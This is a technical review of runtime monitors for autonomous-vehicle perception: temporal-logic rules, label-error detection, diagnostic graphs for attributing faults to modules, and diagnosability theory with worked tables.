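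*Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* (Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues, 2023) uses TQTL to compare two detectors in fog and at night. It tests them on ten short clips cut from YouTube dashcam videos, each with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. One detector is YOLOv3, from 2018. The other, IA-YOLO, uses a small network to choose the settings of image filters that reduce fog or adjust brightness and contrast, then runs YOLOv3 on the filtered image.

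The rule requires that whenever a pedestrian is detected with a confidence of at least 0.3, the confidence stay above 0.25 for the next four frames. Mallick and colleagues chose such low thresholds because detectors perform worse in these conditions. Each number in the table is the robustness for one clip.

| | YOLOv3 | IA-YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.29, 0.51 |
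| Night | 0.28, 0.10, −0.25, 0.07, 0.29, −0.25 | 0.54, 0.22, 0.22, 0.30, 0.58, 0.18 |

YOLOv3 broke the rule in six of the ten clips and IA-YOLO in none. All six violations have the value −0.25, which is a confidence of zero minus the threshold of 0.25. YOLOv3 therefore probably lost the pedestrian completely in at least one frame of each of those six clips.

The clips have no labels, so Mallick and colleagues did not check the violations against ground truth. But they had picked clips with a pedestrian in view, so the violations are probably real errors. A pedestrian walking out of the image would also break the rule, but that explanation is unlikely because IA-YOLO satisfied the rule on the same clips.

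The positive values are harder to interpret. If YOLOv3 detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.32 in every frame, the robustness is 0.32 − 0.25 = 0.07. If its confidence peaks at 0.23, the rule never applies, and the robustness is also 0.3 − 0.23 = 0.07. YOLOv3's 0.07 at night could therefore mean that it tracked the pedestrian steadily or never detected the pedestrian with enough confidence. Only values above 0.3 rule out the second explanation, and five of IA-YOLO's ten values are that high. Even these don't show that IA-YOLO found the pedestrian early, because frames before the first detection cannot violate the rule.

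The filters probably help in fog, where the two detectors differ in every clip. But ten hand-picked clips cannot show how often either detector fails on the road. Mallick and colleagues also mention cases where IA-YOLO fell below the required confidence in one of several consecutive frames, although all ten of its values are positive.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) reports that its image-based monitors meet a statistical coverage guarantee on Waymo driving data.

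### Alarms that people have checked

In their work on model assertions, Kang and colleagues drew 50 random alarms for each rule and checked by hand whether the detector had made an error. They used SSD (2016) for camera images and SECOND (2018) with PointPillars (2019) for lidar.

| Rule | Data | Alarms with a real detector error |
|---|---|---|
| An object must not vanish and return ("flicker") | Street video at night | 96% |
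| An object must not be present only briefly ("appear") | Street video at night | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes must not overlap heavily ("multibox") | Street video and nuScenes | 100% |
| Lidar and camera boxes must match ("agree") | nuScenes | 98% |

With a sample of 50, a result of 88% is compatible with a true precision of about 76% to 94%, and even a perfect score doesn't exclude a true precision of 94%.

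A bigger problem is that the camera detector, SSD, was weak. Its developers had trained it on still photographs, and before retraining it reached an mAP of 34.4% on the street video and only 10.6% on nuScenes. It made so many errors that even random alarms would often have been correct. The high precision would mean more if Kang and colleagues had also checked 50 random frames for comparison.

The rules found errors that the common method of inspecting low-confidence detections would have missed. On the street video, some of the errors behind the alarms had a higher confidence than 94% of all boxes. An algorithm that used the rules to help pick training frames reached an mAP of 62% with 40% fewer labels than random selection or selection by low confidence. But Kang and colleagues inspected only frames with alarms, so they did not measure the rules' recall.

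*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) tested Fixy, which learns from labels which values are normal. The tests used 46 scenes from the public Lyft Level 5 dataset and 13 from an internal dataset. To find objects that human labelers had missed, the team inspected up to ten unlabeled tracks per scene from a lidar detector.

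| Ranking method | Precision, Lyft | Precision, internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixy | 69% | 76% |
| Hand-written rule, sorted by detector confidence | 39% | 71% |
| Hand-written rule, in random order | 32% | 49% |

Fixy's lead over sorting by confidence is large on the Lyft data and small on the internal data. Kang and colleagues had trained the internal detector on labels that auditors had corrected, so its confidence was a better guide. With that detector, a simple rule came close to the learned method.

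The Lyft figures also cover only the 32 of 46 scenes in which the team had found label errors. In a scene without a missing label, every candidate is a false alarm. If Fixy had listed candidates in the other 14 scenes and all had been wrong, its average precision would have fallen from 69% to 48%. An auditor who does not know in advance which scenes contain errors should expect precision closer to 48%.

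Another experiment used Fixy to find the detector's own errors in five Lyft scenes, without human labels as input. The team first removed all errors that the flicker, appear and multibox rules had already caught. Of Fixy's top ten candidates per scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% for candidates chosen by the detector's uncertainty. The detector had assigned some of the errors a confidence of 95%.

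This experiment shows that the hand-written rules left many real errors undetected, which their precision does not measure. Of the 50 candidates, 41 (82%) were errors that all three rules had missed. Many belonged to tracks with no gaps and more than two detections, so neither the flicker rule nor the appear rule applied. The rules' recall is unknown because the total number of errors in the five scenes is unknown.

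### Studies that measured recall

Kang and colleagues measured Fixy's recall for missing labels in one 15-second scene from the internal dataset. They searched the whole scene and found 24 objects that the labelers had missed. Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates for each class included 18 of them, a recall of 75%. The team considers this representative of the larger dataset. But with only 24 objects, the true value could plausibly lie between 55% and 88%, even before allowing for differences between scenes. The Lyft data had too many errors for the team to repeat the measurement there.

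A thorough search can also miss objects. Fixy found a motorcycle close to the vehicle that the company's own auditors had overlooked. It was visible for less than a second between other vehicles. If both the auditors and the monitor miss objects like this, the measured recall is too high.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, built a much larger reference for one class, pedestrians, using images from KITTI. Annotators first marked every person they could find, using two procedures to reduce the chance of missing someone. Eleven annotators then judged whether each box contained a real human, and eleven judged what the person was doing. When they disagreed, the team asked eleven more annotators. At least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed.

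The team then tested three automatic methods that look for label errors by comparing the labels with the output of a detector, either YOLOX or Cascade R-CNN. Even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. Part of the reason is that most candidates come from boxes the detector predicts, so if a pedestrian is missing from both the detector's output and the labels, there is no box to inspect. The methods also check single images, so this result does not show how well a temporal rule would do on the same labels.

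Such references are rare because they take so much work to make. Drawing a box took an average of 104 seconds of human time and validating it took another 125 seconds, for a total of almost four minutes per box, not including the time spent removing duplicates by hand.

*TRIM*, which monitors a lidar detector's internal activations, measures recall for detector errors. The test ran CenterPoint, a 2021 detector, on 6,019 frames from 150 nuScenes scenes. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one labeled road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. A road user counted as detected if the detector placed an object of the right class within 3 metres of the labeled position. By this definition, 918 frames (15%) were errors.

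The false-alarm rates given earlier look different when converted into precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which is what matters to someone responding to them.

| Share of error frames caught | Frames with an alarm | Alarms with a real error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,680 | 27% |
| 80% | about 3,300 | 22% |
| 95% | about 4,740 | 18% |

Random alarms would be right 15% of the time. At 95% recall, the monitor is therefore only slightly better than chance, and it raises an alarm in almost four out of five frames.

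Giving the monitor four frames instead of one raised its AUROC slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. AUROC is the probability that the monitor rates a random frame with an error as more suspicious than a random frame without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating a frame as more suspicious when the detector's highest confidence in it was lower did worse than guessing, at 0.436. Frames with a missed object tend to contain many other objects, and the detector is usually highly confident about at least one of them.

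TRIM's low precision is consistent with the 88 to 100% that Kang and colleagues found for their rules, because missed objects are harder to detect than flickering ones. TRIM's developers recommend combining its signal with other evidence. The rules have high precision but unknown recall, while TRIM can reach high recall only with very low precision, so it's misleading to quote precision or recall alone.

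All three recall measurements are for monitors or search methods other than temporal-logic formulas. Researchers could measure the recall of a TQTL or STPL rule by running it on a current detector's output for a labeled recording and counting the errors that raise no alarm. They would first have to decide whether to count events or frames. If a detector loses a pedestrian for 20 frames and the monitor raises an alarm only in the first, the monitor has caught the one event but only one of the 20 frames.

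### When the reference labels are wrong

Measuring recall this way also requires accurate labels. If a detector correctly reports a pedestrian whom the labelers overlooked, the evaluation counts the detection as a phantom and the lack of an alarm as a miss by the monitor. If the detector also overlooks the pedestrian, the evaluation records no error, so a justified alarm counts as false. Penquitt and colleagues found that 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed in the KITTI images they checked. Label errors at that rate could noticeably distort both precision and recall.

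Labels can also be in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes and a private one. A sensor records different objects at slightly different moments, so labels that aren't corrected for this misplace moving objects. The errors were largest for fast-moving objects and reached 2.5 metres, the distance a car at 90 km/h covers in a tenth of a second.

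The correction method moves the boxes so they follow physically possible paths and match the sensor data in space and time. It resembles a consistency check, but it repairs the labels instead of raising an alarm. The errors changed detector scores by more than a new detector typically improves them. An error of 2.5 metres would also use up most of the 3-metre tolerance in TRIM's test, although that test used a different dataset.

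*AutoVDC* (2025) automates part of the search for wrong labels. A detector flags suspicious labels, and a vision-language model judges whether each one is wrong. The method found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI. Without extra training, the vision-language models were good at spotting errors of meaning, such as a wrong class, but had trouble judging whether a box was in the right place. That makes them a poor substitute for human inspection when a rule concerns positions or overlaps.

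The 39 confirmed errors also show that a check can find errors without finding most of them. Penquitt and colleagues recovered hundreds of label errors in KITTI for pedestrians alone. The two studies may not cover the same images or kinds of error, so we can't calculate AutoVDC's recall from these numbers. But a reader who saw only the 39 could easily conclude that KITTI's labels are almost perfect.

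### Weighting errors by danger

The precision and recall figures above give dangerous errors no extra weight. A parked car missed 45 metres away counts as much as a pedestrian missed 5 metres ahead. In the KITTI reference, many of the additional pedestrians are small in the image and so probably far from the vehicle. A method that misses two thirds of the label errors may therefore be missing mostly distant people, but the overall figure does not show whether it is.

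Two of the studies take limited account of distance. Fixy used an object's distance from the vehicle as a feature to rank missing labels, so that the more serious ones could come first. The team dropped this feature in the experiment on detector errors, where it would have been most relevant to a monitor on the road. TRIM's test counts only objects in the corridor ahead, which excludes a parked car on a side street but treats everything inside it alike.

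*Risk Ranked Recall* proposes sorting objects into three ranks, using a physical model of collision risk, and calculating a detector's recall separately for each rank. The same method would work for monitors. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 errors about distant objects but only 2 of 10 errors about objects on a collision course, its overall recall is 84%, but its recall for the dangerous errors is 20%.

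Measuring recall separately for dangerous errors requires more data, because these errors are rare. If a recording contains only ten, catching one more raises recall by ten percentage points. A reliable estimate would take hundreds of dangerous errors, which researchers would have to collect from very long recordings or provoke in a simulator.

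## Diagnostic graphs: inferring which module has failed

If a lidar detector reports a pedestrian and the camera detector reports an empty road, a consistency check raises an alarm but doesn't show which detector is wrong. The camera detector may have missed a real person, in which case the vehicle should brake, or the lidar detector may have reported a person who isn't there. Combining several checks can sometimes distinguish these cases, because a faulty module affects only the checks that use its output.

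Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed this idea into a method that uses what they call a diagnostic graph. They separate fault detection, which is determining whether anything is wrong, from fault identification, which is determining what is wrong. Identification can help a vehicle respond appropriately, engineers see which module needs more work, and investigators reconstruct an accident. The method only diagnoses faults, so engineers still have to decide how the vehicle responds to each one.

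### Modules, failure modes and tests

The paper's simplest perception system has three modules, each with one output.

| Module | Failure mode of the module | Failure mode of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | input unlike the training data | missed or phantom obstacle |
| Camera detector | input unlike the training data | missed or phantom obstacle |
| Sensor fusion | wrong matching of obstacles | missed or phantom obstacle |

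Modules and outputs have separate failure modes because a monitor can check whether an output is plausible but can rarely measure whether a neural network is failing internally. At any moment, each failure mode is either active or inactive.

A diagnostic test returns PASS or FAIL, and its scope is the set of failure modes it concerns. This system has two tests. The lidar-camera test compares the obstacles from the lidar and camera detectors, so its scope contains the failure modes of both outputs. The camera-fusion test does the same for the camera and fused obstacles. The two results together are called the syndrome, for example (FAIL, FAIL).

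Prior constraints express knowledge that doesn't come from the tests. One such constraint is that a module has failed if its output is wrong. Another might be that two failure modes can't be active at the same time. The diagnostic graph has a node for each failure mode, test and constraint, and edges connect each test or constraint to the failure modes it concerns. Designers have to list the failure modes in advance, but they can add an "unknown" failure mode to any module.

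What a test really checks depends on its code. For their experiments with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, Antonante and colleagues wrote three tests for each pair of outputs. They apply only to the area that both sensors cover:

- The misdetection test fails if the two outputs contain different numbers of obstacles.
- The misposition test matches each obstacle with a nearby one from the other output and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart.
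- The misclassification test fails if the two obstacles in any pair have different classes.

Suppose the camera detector misses a pedestrian and reports a phantom car 20 metres away. Both outputs contain one obstacle, so the misdetection test passes. The matching then pairs the phantom car with the pedestrian, and the other two tests fail. The monitor detects a fault but attributes it to the wrong failure modes.

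### A temporal logic formula as a test

A temporal logic formula can be added to the graph as another test, which returns FAIL when the formula is false. Antonante and colleagues give the TQTL rule about the cyclist as an example. They say the test spans five diagnostic graphs, one per frame, but the rule requires six.

The formula doesn't specify the test's scope, so an engineer has to work it out. The cyclist rule fails if the detector changes the class, loses the object or reports too low a confidence. It also fails if the tracker gives the cyclist's identifier to someone else. If the engineer leaves the tracker out of the scope, the graph will show the tracker's mistakes as detector failures.

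The journal version of *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) recommends connecting a test to a failure mode when in doubt, because a probabilistic monitor can learn from data to ignore an irrelevant connection but cannot learn a missing one. This doesn't work for a monitor without training, where every unnecessary connection adds another possible explanation for a failed test.

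The graph uses only the formula's verdict, not its robustness or quality value. The journal version suggests that tests could also return a severity, but doesn't try this.

### Three deterministic test models

Inferring faults from a syndrome requires a model of how a test behaves when failure modes in its scope are active. Antonante and colleagues define three deterministic models.

| Active failure modes in the scope | OR | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR |
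|---|---|---|---|
| None | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Some, but not all | FAIL | FAIL | PASS or FAIL |
| All | FAIL | PASS or FAIL | PASS or FAIL |

OR describes an ideal test. Weak-OR allows for two detectors that make the same mistake, for example because they learned from similar data, so comparing their outputs shows no difference. Weaker-OR guarantees only that the test passes when nothing is wrong.

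The 2022 preprint swaps PASS and FAIL in the formal definition of Weak-OR, so a test would fail whenever all outputs were correct. This contradicts the preprint's own explanation. Antonante and colleagues corrected the definition in the journal version, which the table follows.

The misdetection test above can pass when only the camera detector is wrong, so neither OR nor Weak-OR describes it. Antonante and colleagues use Weaker-OR for their deterministic monitor in the Apollo experiments. But even Weaker-OR assumes the check is sound, and the cyclist rule is not sound.

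### One syndrome, five explanations

Antonante and colleagues simplify their analysis of the three-module system by assuming that a module and its output always fail together, and that fusion can produce a correct result from wrong inputs. If both tests fail, at least one of the lidar and camera detectors must be faulty, and so must at least one of the camera detector and the fusion module. Five sets of faults satisfy both conditions: the camera detector alone, any two of the three modules, or all three.

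The smallest explanation is that only the camera detector has failed, which involves two active failure modes, one for the module and one for its output. The other explanations need four or six. If designers can assume that at most two failure modes are ever active at once, the camera detector is the only possible answer. Diagnosability concerns how many simultaneous faults a set of tests can always identify.

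For this syndrome, all three models give the same five explanations. They differ when a test passes:

| Lidar-camera test, camera-fusion test | OR | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL, PASS | lidar | lidar; camera and fusion; all three | any set with lidar or camera |
| PASS, FAIL | fusion | fusion; lidar and camera; all three | any set with camera or fusion |
| PASS, PASS | no fault | no fault; all three | any set, including no fault |

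In the first row, Weaker-OR leaves two smallest explanations, that only the lidar detector has failed or that only the camera detector has. A passed test provides no information under this model, so the monitor cannot use the agreement between camera and fusion to rule out a camera detector failure.

However, the more informative models can give a definite but wrong diagnosis. Suppose the camera detector reports a phantom pedestrian and the fusion module includes it in its output. The lidar-camera test fails, but the camera-fusion test passes because both outputs contain the phantom. OR then allows only one explanation, a fault in the lidar detector, which was the only correct module. Weak-OR also allows the true explanation, that the camera detector and fusion both failed, but still ranks a lidar fault first because it involves only one faulty module.

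A third test comparing lidar with fusion would not help, because it would also fail and a fault in the lidar detector would still be the smallest explanation. When fusion copies an error from one of its inputs, its output is not independent evidence. A radar detector would be more useful because it doesn't depend on the camera.

### Noisy-OR: adding probabilities

Real tests sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss faults. The Noisy-OR model gives each failure mode i in a test's scope two probabilities. If the failure mode is active, it triggers the test with the detection probability dᵢ. If it is inactive, it triggers a false alarm with the probability aᵢ. The test passes only if nothing triggers it:

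Pr(PASS) = product of (1 − dᵢ) over the active failure modes × product of (1 − aᵢ) over the inactive ones

When d = 0.9 and a = 0.05 for both failure modes in each test, a test with neither active passes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.0975. If one is active, the test fails with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. If both are active, it fails with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

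The likelihood of the syndrome (FAIL, FAIL) is the product of the two tests' probabilities of failing. The last three columns also account for how often modules fail, and give the probability of each explanation if every module independently fails in 1%, 5% or 50% of frames.

| Faulty modules | Likelihood of (FAIL, FAIL) | 1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 48% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Lidar | 0.088 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
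| Camera | 0.819 | 42% | 62% | 18% |
| Fusion | 0.088 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Lidar and camera | 0.896 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 19% |
| Camera and fusion | 0.896 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 19% |
| Lidar and fusion | 0.819 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 18% |
| All three | 0.980 | below 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |

The likelihood alone favors a fault in all three modules, because more faults make failed tests more probable, but the fault rates counteract this. At a fault rate of 5%, the most probable explanation is a fault in the camera detector alone, which is also the smallest explanation. At 1%, two false alarms are slightly more probable than a camera fault. None of the deterministic models above allows that conclusion, because in each of them a failed test implies a fault.

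With these test probabilities, the camera detector remains the best single diagnosis if the modules share a fault rate between about 1.2% and 48%. Unequal rates can also change the diagnosis. If lidar and fusion each fail in 20% of frames and the camera detector in 5%, the probability that lidar and fusion have both failed is 29%, compared with 25% for the camera detector alone.

Noisy-OR has a serious weakness when a test compares two outputs. It assumes the test almost never passes if both outputs are wrong (1% in this example), but if both detectors miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the test passes. Weak-OR allows for this case. The framework also accepts other probability tables, so an engineer could set a higher chance of passing when both outputs are wrong. Estimating that probability would require enough recorded cases of shared errors.

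### Three ways to infer the faults

Antonante and colleagues offer three inference methods. They differ mainly in how much they learn from data.

The deterministic method searches for the smallest set of active failure modes that satisfies every test result and constraint. Write each failure mode as 1 if it is active and 0 if not. With Weaker-OR tests and the syndrome (FAIL, FAIL), the task is to minimise the sum of all six values under these conditions:

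- lidar output + camera output ≥ 1
- camera output + fused output ≥ 1
- each module ≥ its own output

Setting the camera detector and its output to 1 satisfies all the conditions with an objective value of 2. If an output has three failure modes, as in the Apollo experiments, the last condition becomes "module ≥ one third of the sum of the output's failure modes". Since the module's value must be a whole number, a single active failure mode then forces it to 1.

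This method needs no training data. The problem is NP-complete in general, but integer programming solves it quickly for the tens to hundreds of failure modes typical here. If several explanations are equally small, the integer programming solver returns only one. A constraint solver can list them all, which is safer when a tie could lead the vehicle to trust the wrong sensor.

The second method uses a factor graph, which represents a large probability distribution as a product of small functions. Each test and constraint in the diagnostic graph contributes one function. The product, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the probability of each possible set of faults, as in the table above. The monitor reports the most probable set.

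With six failure modes, a program can try all 64 combinations. The Apollo graph has 16 failure modes, which give 65,536 combinations. With 100 failure modes, trying every combination is impossible. The monitor therefore uses belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange summaries of how well each state fits. The result is exact if the graph has no loops. The simplified three-module graph has none, but a constraint linking fusion to both its inputs creates one, which makes the result approximate.

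Training the factor graph requires recordings in which the true state of every failure mode is known. Training adjusts the graph's functions so that the true set of faults scores higher than incorrect sets, with a larger penalty for sets with more errors. It optimizes for correct diagnoses rather than accurate probabilities, so the learned values are not measured error rates.

The third method trains a graph neural network to predict the faults directly. Each failure mode and test result becomes a node, and edges connect all nodes that belong to the same test or constraint. A test node's vector initially encodes the test result, while a failure-mode node's vector encodes how often that failure mode was active in the training data. In each layer, every node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours. After the last layer, the network classifies each failure mode as active or inactive.

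This network can learn patterns that Noisy-OR excludes, such as shared errors that make a test pass. But it classifies each node separately, so its answers can violate the constraints. For example, it could report both a wrong camera output and a working camera detector. The factor graph is easier to inspect because each function corresponds to a test or constraint that an engineer wrote.

### Where the training labels come from

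Both learned methods need ground truth for training, although the finished monitor runs without it. Antonante and colleagues took it from a driving simulator, which provides the position and class of every object. They compared each module's output with the true objects, using the same three tests for misdetection, misposition and misclassification. The training set contained 1,320 graphs at intervals of 0.3 seconds, or less than seven minutes of simulated driving.

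The labels mark a module as faulty if and only if its output is wrong. When the camera detector reports a phantom object and fusion accepts it, both modules count as faulty, even if fusion worked as designed. A monitor trained on these labels learns which outputs are wrong, but not where an error began. That may be enough for a vehicle in motion, but an engineer who wants to know which module to improve would need labels that separate fusion's own mistakes from errors caused by its inputs.

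Recordings of normal driving contain few faults. The journal version by Antonante and colleagues therefore recommends fairly balanced training data and names several sources:

- recordings of situations in which a safety driver had to take over
- simulator searches for scenes that make perception fail
- recordings that a slower offline system has labeled, using both earlier and later frames

Developers can also discard some of the fault-free frames, but this distorts the probabilities that the monitor learns. If each module is faulty in half of the training frames, the monitor may learn a 50% fault rate for each one. Two failed tests then lead it to diagnose all three modules as faulty, as the 50% column in the table shows. At a true fault rate of 1%, the most probable explanation for the same test results is that no module is faulty.

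### Stacking graphs over time

A temporal diagnostic graph contains one copy of the ordinary graph for each of several moments. Each copy has its own failure modes, because a detector can be wrong in one frame and right in the next. Engineers add tests and constraints that connect the copies, such as a rule that an obstacle must not disappear while it is within the sensor's view.

A rule of this kind can resolve the mismatch between camera and lidar without a third sensor. Suppose both detectors report a pedestrian in one frame, but only the lidar detector does in the next. The lidar-camera test fails in the later frame, so one of the two outputs there is wrong. The rule about vanishing obstacles also fails for the camera, so its output is wrong in one of the two frames. A fault in the later camera output is enough to explain both results. Blaming the lidar detector would require a second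 fault to explain why the pedestrian vanished from the camera output.

This works only because the camera detector had found the pedestrian earlier. If it never reports the pedestrian, no detection disappears, so the temporal test passes and the two detectors are equally suspect again.

In a factor graph, constraints can also express how long faults tend to last. Suppose the lidar-camera test fails in one frame but the camera-fusion test passes. With the Noisy-OR numbers from above and a fault rate of 5%, the most probable explanation based on that frame alone is a false alarm, at 64%, while the probability that only the camera detector is faulty is 3%. If the camera detector was certainly faulty in the previous frame, and 80% of such faults last until the next one, the probability that only the camera detector is faulty rises to 69%. The camera-fusion test therefore probably missed the fault.

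Antonante and colleagues stacked two graphs in their experiments. Their temporal tests compare the obstacles a sensor detects at consecutive moments, using the same three checks as before. Because obstacles move, the test first shifts each one by its estimated velocity times the elapsed time. If the sensor provides no velocity, the test uses an average speed for the object's class and adapts the 2.5-metre limit to the added uncertainty. Both versions use these tests, but only the probabilistic one has constraints linking a module's state from one moment to the next. The deterministic version therefore counts a fault that lasts two frames as two separate faults.

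## Diagnosability: how many faults can be told apart

Diagnosability is the largest number of simultaneous faults up to which the smallest explanation for a set of test results is always the true one. With more faults than that, the smallest explanation can be wrong. An engineer can calculate this number before the vehicle drives, from the list of tests and an assumption about how they behave.

### Computers that test each other

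The idea comes from computer maintenance. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966; journal version 1967) expected future computers to consist of single-chip units that could test one another. However, the unit running a test may also be faulty. In their model, a working unit always returns the right result about the unit it tests, while a faulty unit can return PASS or FAIL regardless of the other unit's state, so its results are useless.

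A system is "one-step t-fault diagnosable" if the test results always identify every faulty unit when at most t units are faulty. Five units, A to E, can be arranged in a loop where each unit tests the next and E tests A.

| Test | Only B is faulty | B and C are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A tests B | FAIL | FAIL |
| B tests C | PASS or FAIL | PASS or FAIL |
| C tests D | PASS | PASS or FAIL |
| D tests E | PASS | PASS |
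| E tests A | PASS | PASS |

If C returns PASS for D, the two columns can be identical. Only B tests C, and B is faulty, so there is no reliable test of C. A single fault always produces a recognisable pattern in this loop, but two faults may not, so the loop is diagnosable for t = 1 and not for t = 2.

Preparata and colleagues proved two necessary conditions:

- The system needs at least 2t + 1 units. Suppose there are only four units and t is 2. If C and D are faulty, A and B return PASS for each other and FAIL for C and D. C and D may happen to return exactly the reverse. The results would then be the same if A and B were the faulty pair.
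- Each unit needs at least t testers. If a unit has fewer and all of them are faulty, no reliable test of that unit remains. The unit itself could be one more fault without exceeding t.

If each unit tests the next t units around the circle, the arrangement meets both minimums and is diagnosable. For five units and two faults, this takes ten tests instead of the loop's five.

The conditions are not always sufficient. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) shows that they are sufficient if no two units test each other, and gives the exact conditions for the general case. The general case applies to perception because comparing two detectors tests each against the other.

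Preparata and colleagues also considered sequential diagnosis, where it is enough to find one faulty unit, replace it and rerun the tests. The loop of five allows this for two faults, since B is faulty in both columns. For 14 units and up to six faults, 24 tests suffice, while one-step diagnosis needs at least 84. A vehicle can't replace its camera while driving. It could ignore the camera's output, but it would then lose every test that uses it.

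### The conditions for a perception system

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) applied this model to perception, and Antonante and colleagues extended it in 2022. They call a diagnostic graph κ-diagnosable if the syndrome is enough to identify all active failure modes whenever there are at most κ of them, so two different sets of at most κ active failure modes can never produce the same syndrome.

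Under the Weak-OR model, the result of a test that compares camera and lidar outputs is unreliable only if both outputs are wrong. If the camera output is right, the result shows whether the lidar output is right too, and vice versa. For diagnosability, the comparison is therefore equivalent to two units testing each other. Two sets of faults can be told apart only if some test compares an output that is right under both sets with an output that is wrong under just one of them.

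Antonante and colleagues' Theorem 18 adapts the conditions from the computer literature. It applies if all tests follow Weak-OR and each concerns exactly two failure modes. With N failure modes in total, the graph is κ-diagnosable if

- κ is at most (N − 1) / 2,
- every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests, and
- for every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

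The third condition rules out redundancy that is split into separate groups. Suppose six outputs form two groups of three, and tests compare outputs only within each group. The first two conditions would allow κ = 2. But for q = 1, the third requires every set of three outputs to share tests with at least two outputs outside it, and the two groups share no tests, so κ is 1. If two outputs in the same group are wrong in the same way, the third output looks like the faulty one, and no test against the other group can correct this.

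Adding a test can only make syndromes more distinct, so it never lowers κ. A new sensor can lower κ, however, because the tests must identify its failure modes too. If it has no tests, κ drops to zero, however well the other sensors are covered. Antonante and colleagues therefore suggest also analysing parts of the graph separately. For example, the obstacle detectors may have plenty of redundancy while the traffic-light detector has none, and a single κ for the whole system would not show this difference.

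### A camera, a lidar and a radar

Take three detectors with one failure mode each, and a Weak-OR test for every pair.

| Wrong output | Camera-lidar | Camera-radar | Lidar-radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Camera | FAIL | FAIL | PASS |
| Lidar | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |
| Radar | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| Camera and lidar | PASS or FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |

The first four rows all differ, so κ is at least 1. It cannot be 2, because the last row can look exactly like a radar fault.

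Without the camera-radar test, the first four rows still differ (PASS/PASS, FAIL/PASS, FAIL/FAIL and PASS/FAIL), so diagnosability stays at 1. Removing the lidar-radar test as well reduces it to 0, because the remaining camera-lidar test cannot distinguish a camera fault from a lidar fault and does not check the radar.

The test that seemed superfluous can reveal that something other than a single fault has occurred, a benefit κ doesn't measure. With all three tests, a single fault always causes two failures. If only one test fails, either all three outputs are wrong or one of the tests has returned a wrong result. With two tests, every possible syndrome matches a valid diagnosis, so a false alarm from the camera-lidar test would be mistaken for a camera fault.

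A fourth detector would not raise κ, since (4 − 1) / 2 is less than 2. Identifying any two faults takes at least five outputs, for example from two cameras, two lidars and a radar. Five comparisons in a ring are enough to reach κ = 2. Removing any one of them lowers κ to 1, because two outputs are then each compared with only one other.

Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, study a looser requirement than exact identification. If no more than t units are faulty, the tests must narrow the faults down to a set of at most t + 1 units. One camera, one lidar and a single test between them meet this requirement for t = 1, although their κ is 0. A failed test shows that one of the two is wrong. That can be enough for a vehicle, because it can slow down for any obstacle that either detector reports.

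### Five, three or zero

The Apollo system that Antonante and colleagues used in their experiments has 16 failure modes and 18 tests. They calculated that its κ is 5 with the OR test model, 3 with Weak-OR and 0 with Weaker-OR.

These numbers cover fewer faulty modules than they appear to. A module counts as faulty whenever its output is wrong, so one phantom obstacle in the camera output activates two failure modes, and phantoms from both the camera and lidar detectors activate four. A κ of 3 therefore covers one such module, and a κ of 5 covers two. Under Weak-OR, phantoms from lidar and camera can produce the same syndrome as phantoms from radar and fusion, because the modules within each pair may agree while every comparison across the pairs fails.

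A κ of zero fits the actual tests, since the misdetection test can pass when only one detector is wrong. Under Weaker-OR, any fault might leave every test at PASS, so no syndrome can prove that the system is working. Antonante and colleagues point out that having more than κ faults removes the guarantee of a correct diagnosis but does not make a wrong one certain. The tests as they stand do not provide that guarantee for any number of faults.

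Another check of the theory used a random graph with ten independent failure modes and κ = 4, the highest value the first condition allows for ten modes. It covered every combination of faults and every syndrome each combination could produce. The deterministic monitor made no mistakes as long as fewer than four faults were active. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulated tests were built to obey Weak-OR, and real tests may not.

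### Does stacking frames help?

Theorem 19 states that a temporal diagnostic graph has a κ at least as high as the lowest κ of the graphs it contains. This is because if the total number of faults is no higher than that lowest value, neither is the number in any one frame, so each frame's own tests identify its faults. It follows that stacking more identical graphs never lowers κ (Corollary 20).

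Stacking frames alone doesn't raise κ either, because two sets of faults that look the same within one frame still look the same when all other frames are fault-free. Only tests that connect the frames can raise it. For the camera-lidar-radar system with all three tests, the values are as follows.

| Frames | No tests between frames | Each output also compared with itself in the next frame |
|---|---|---|
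| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |

The value stops at 3 because an output in the first or last frame appears in only three tests, two within its frame and one across time.

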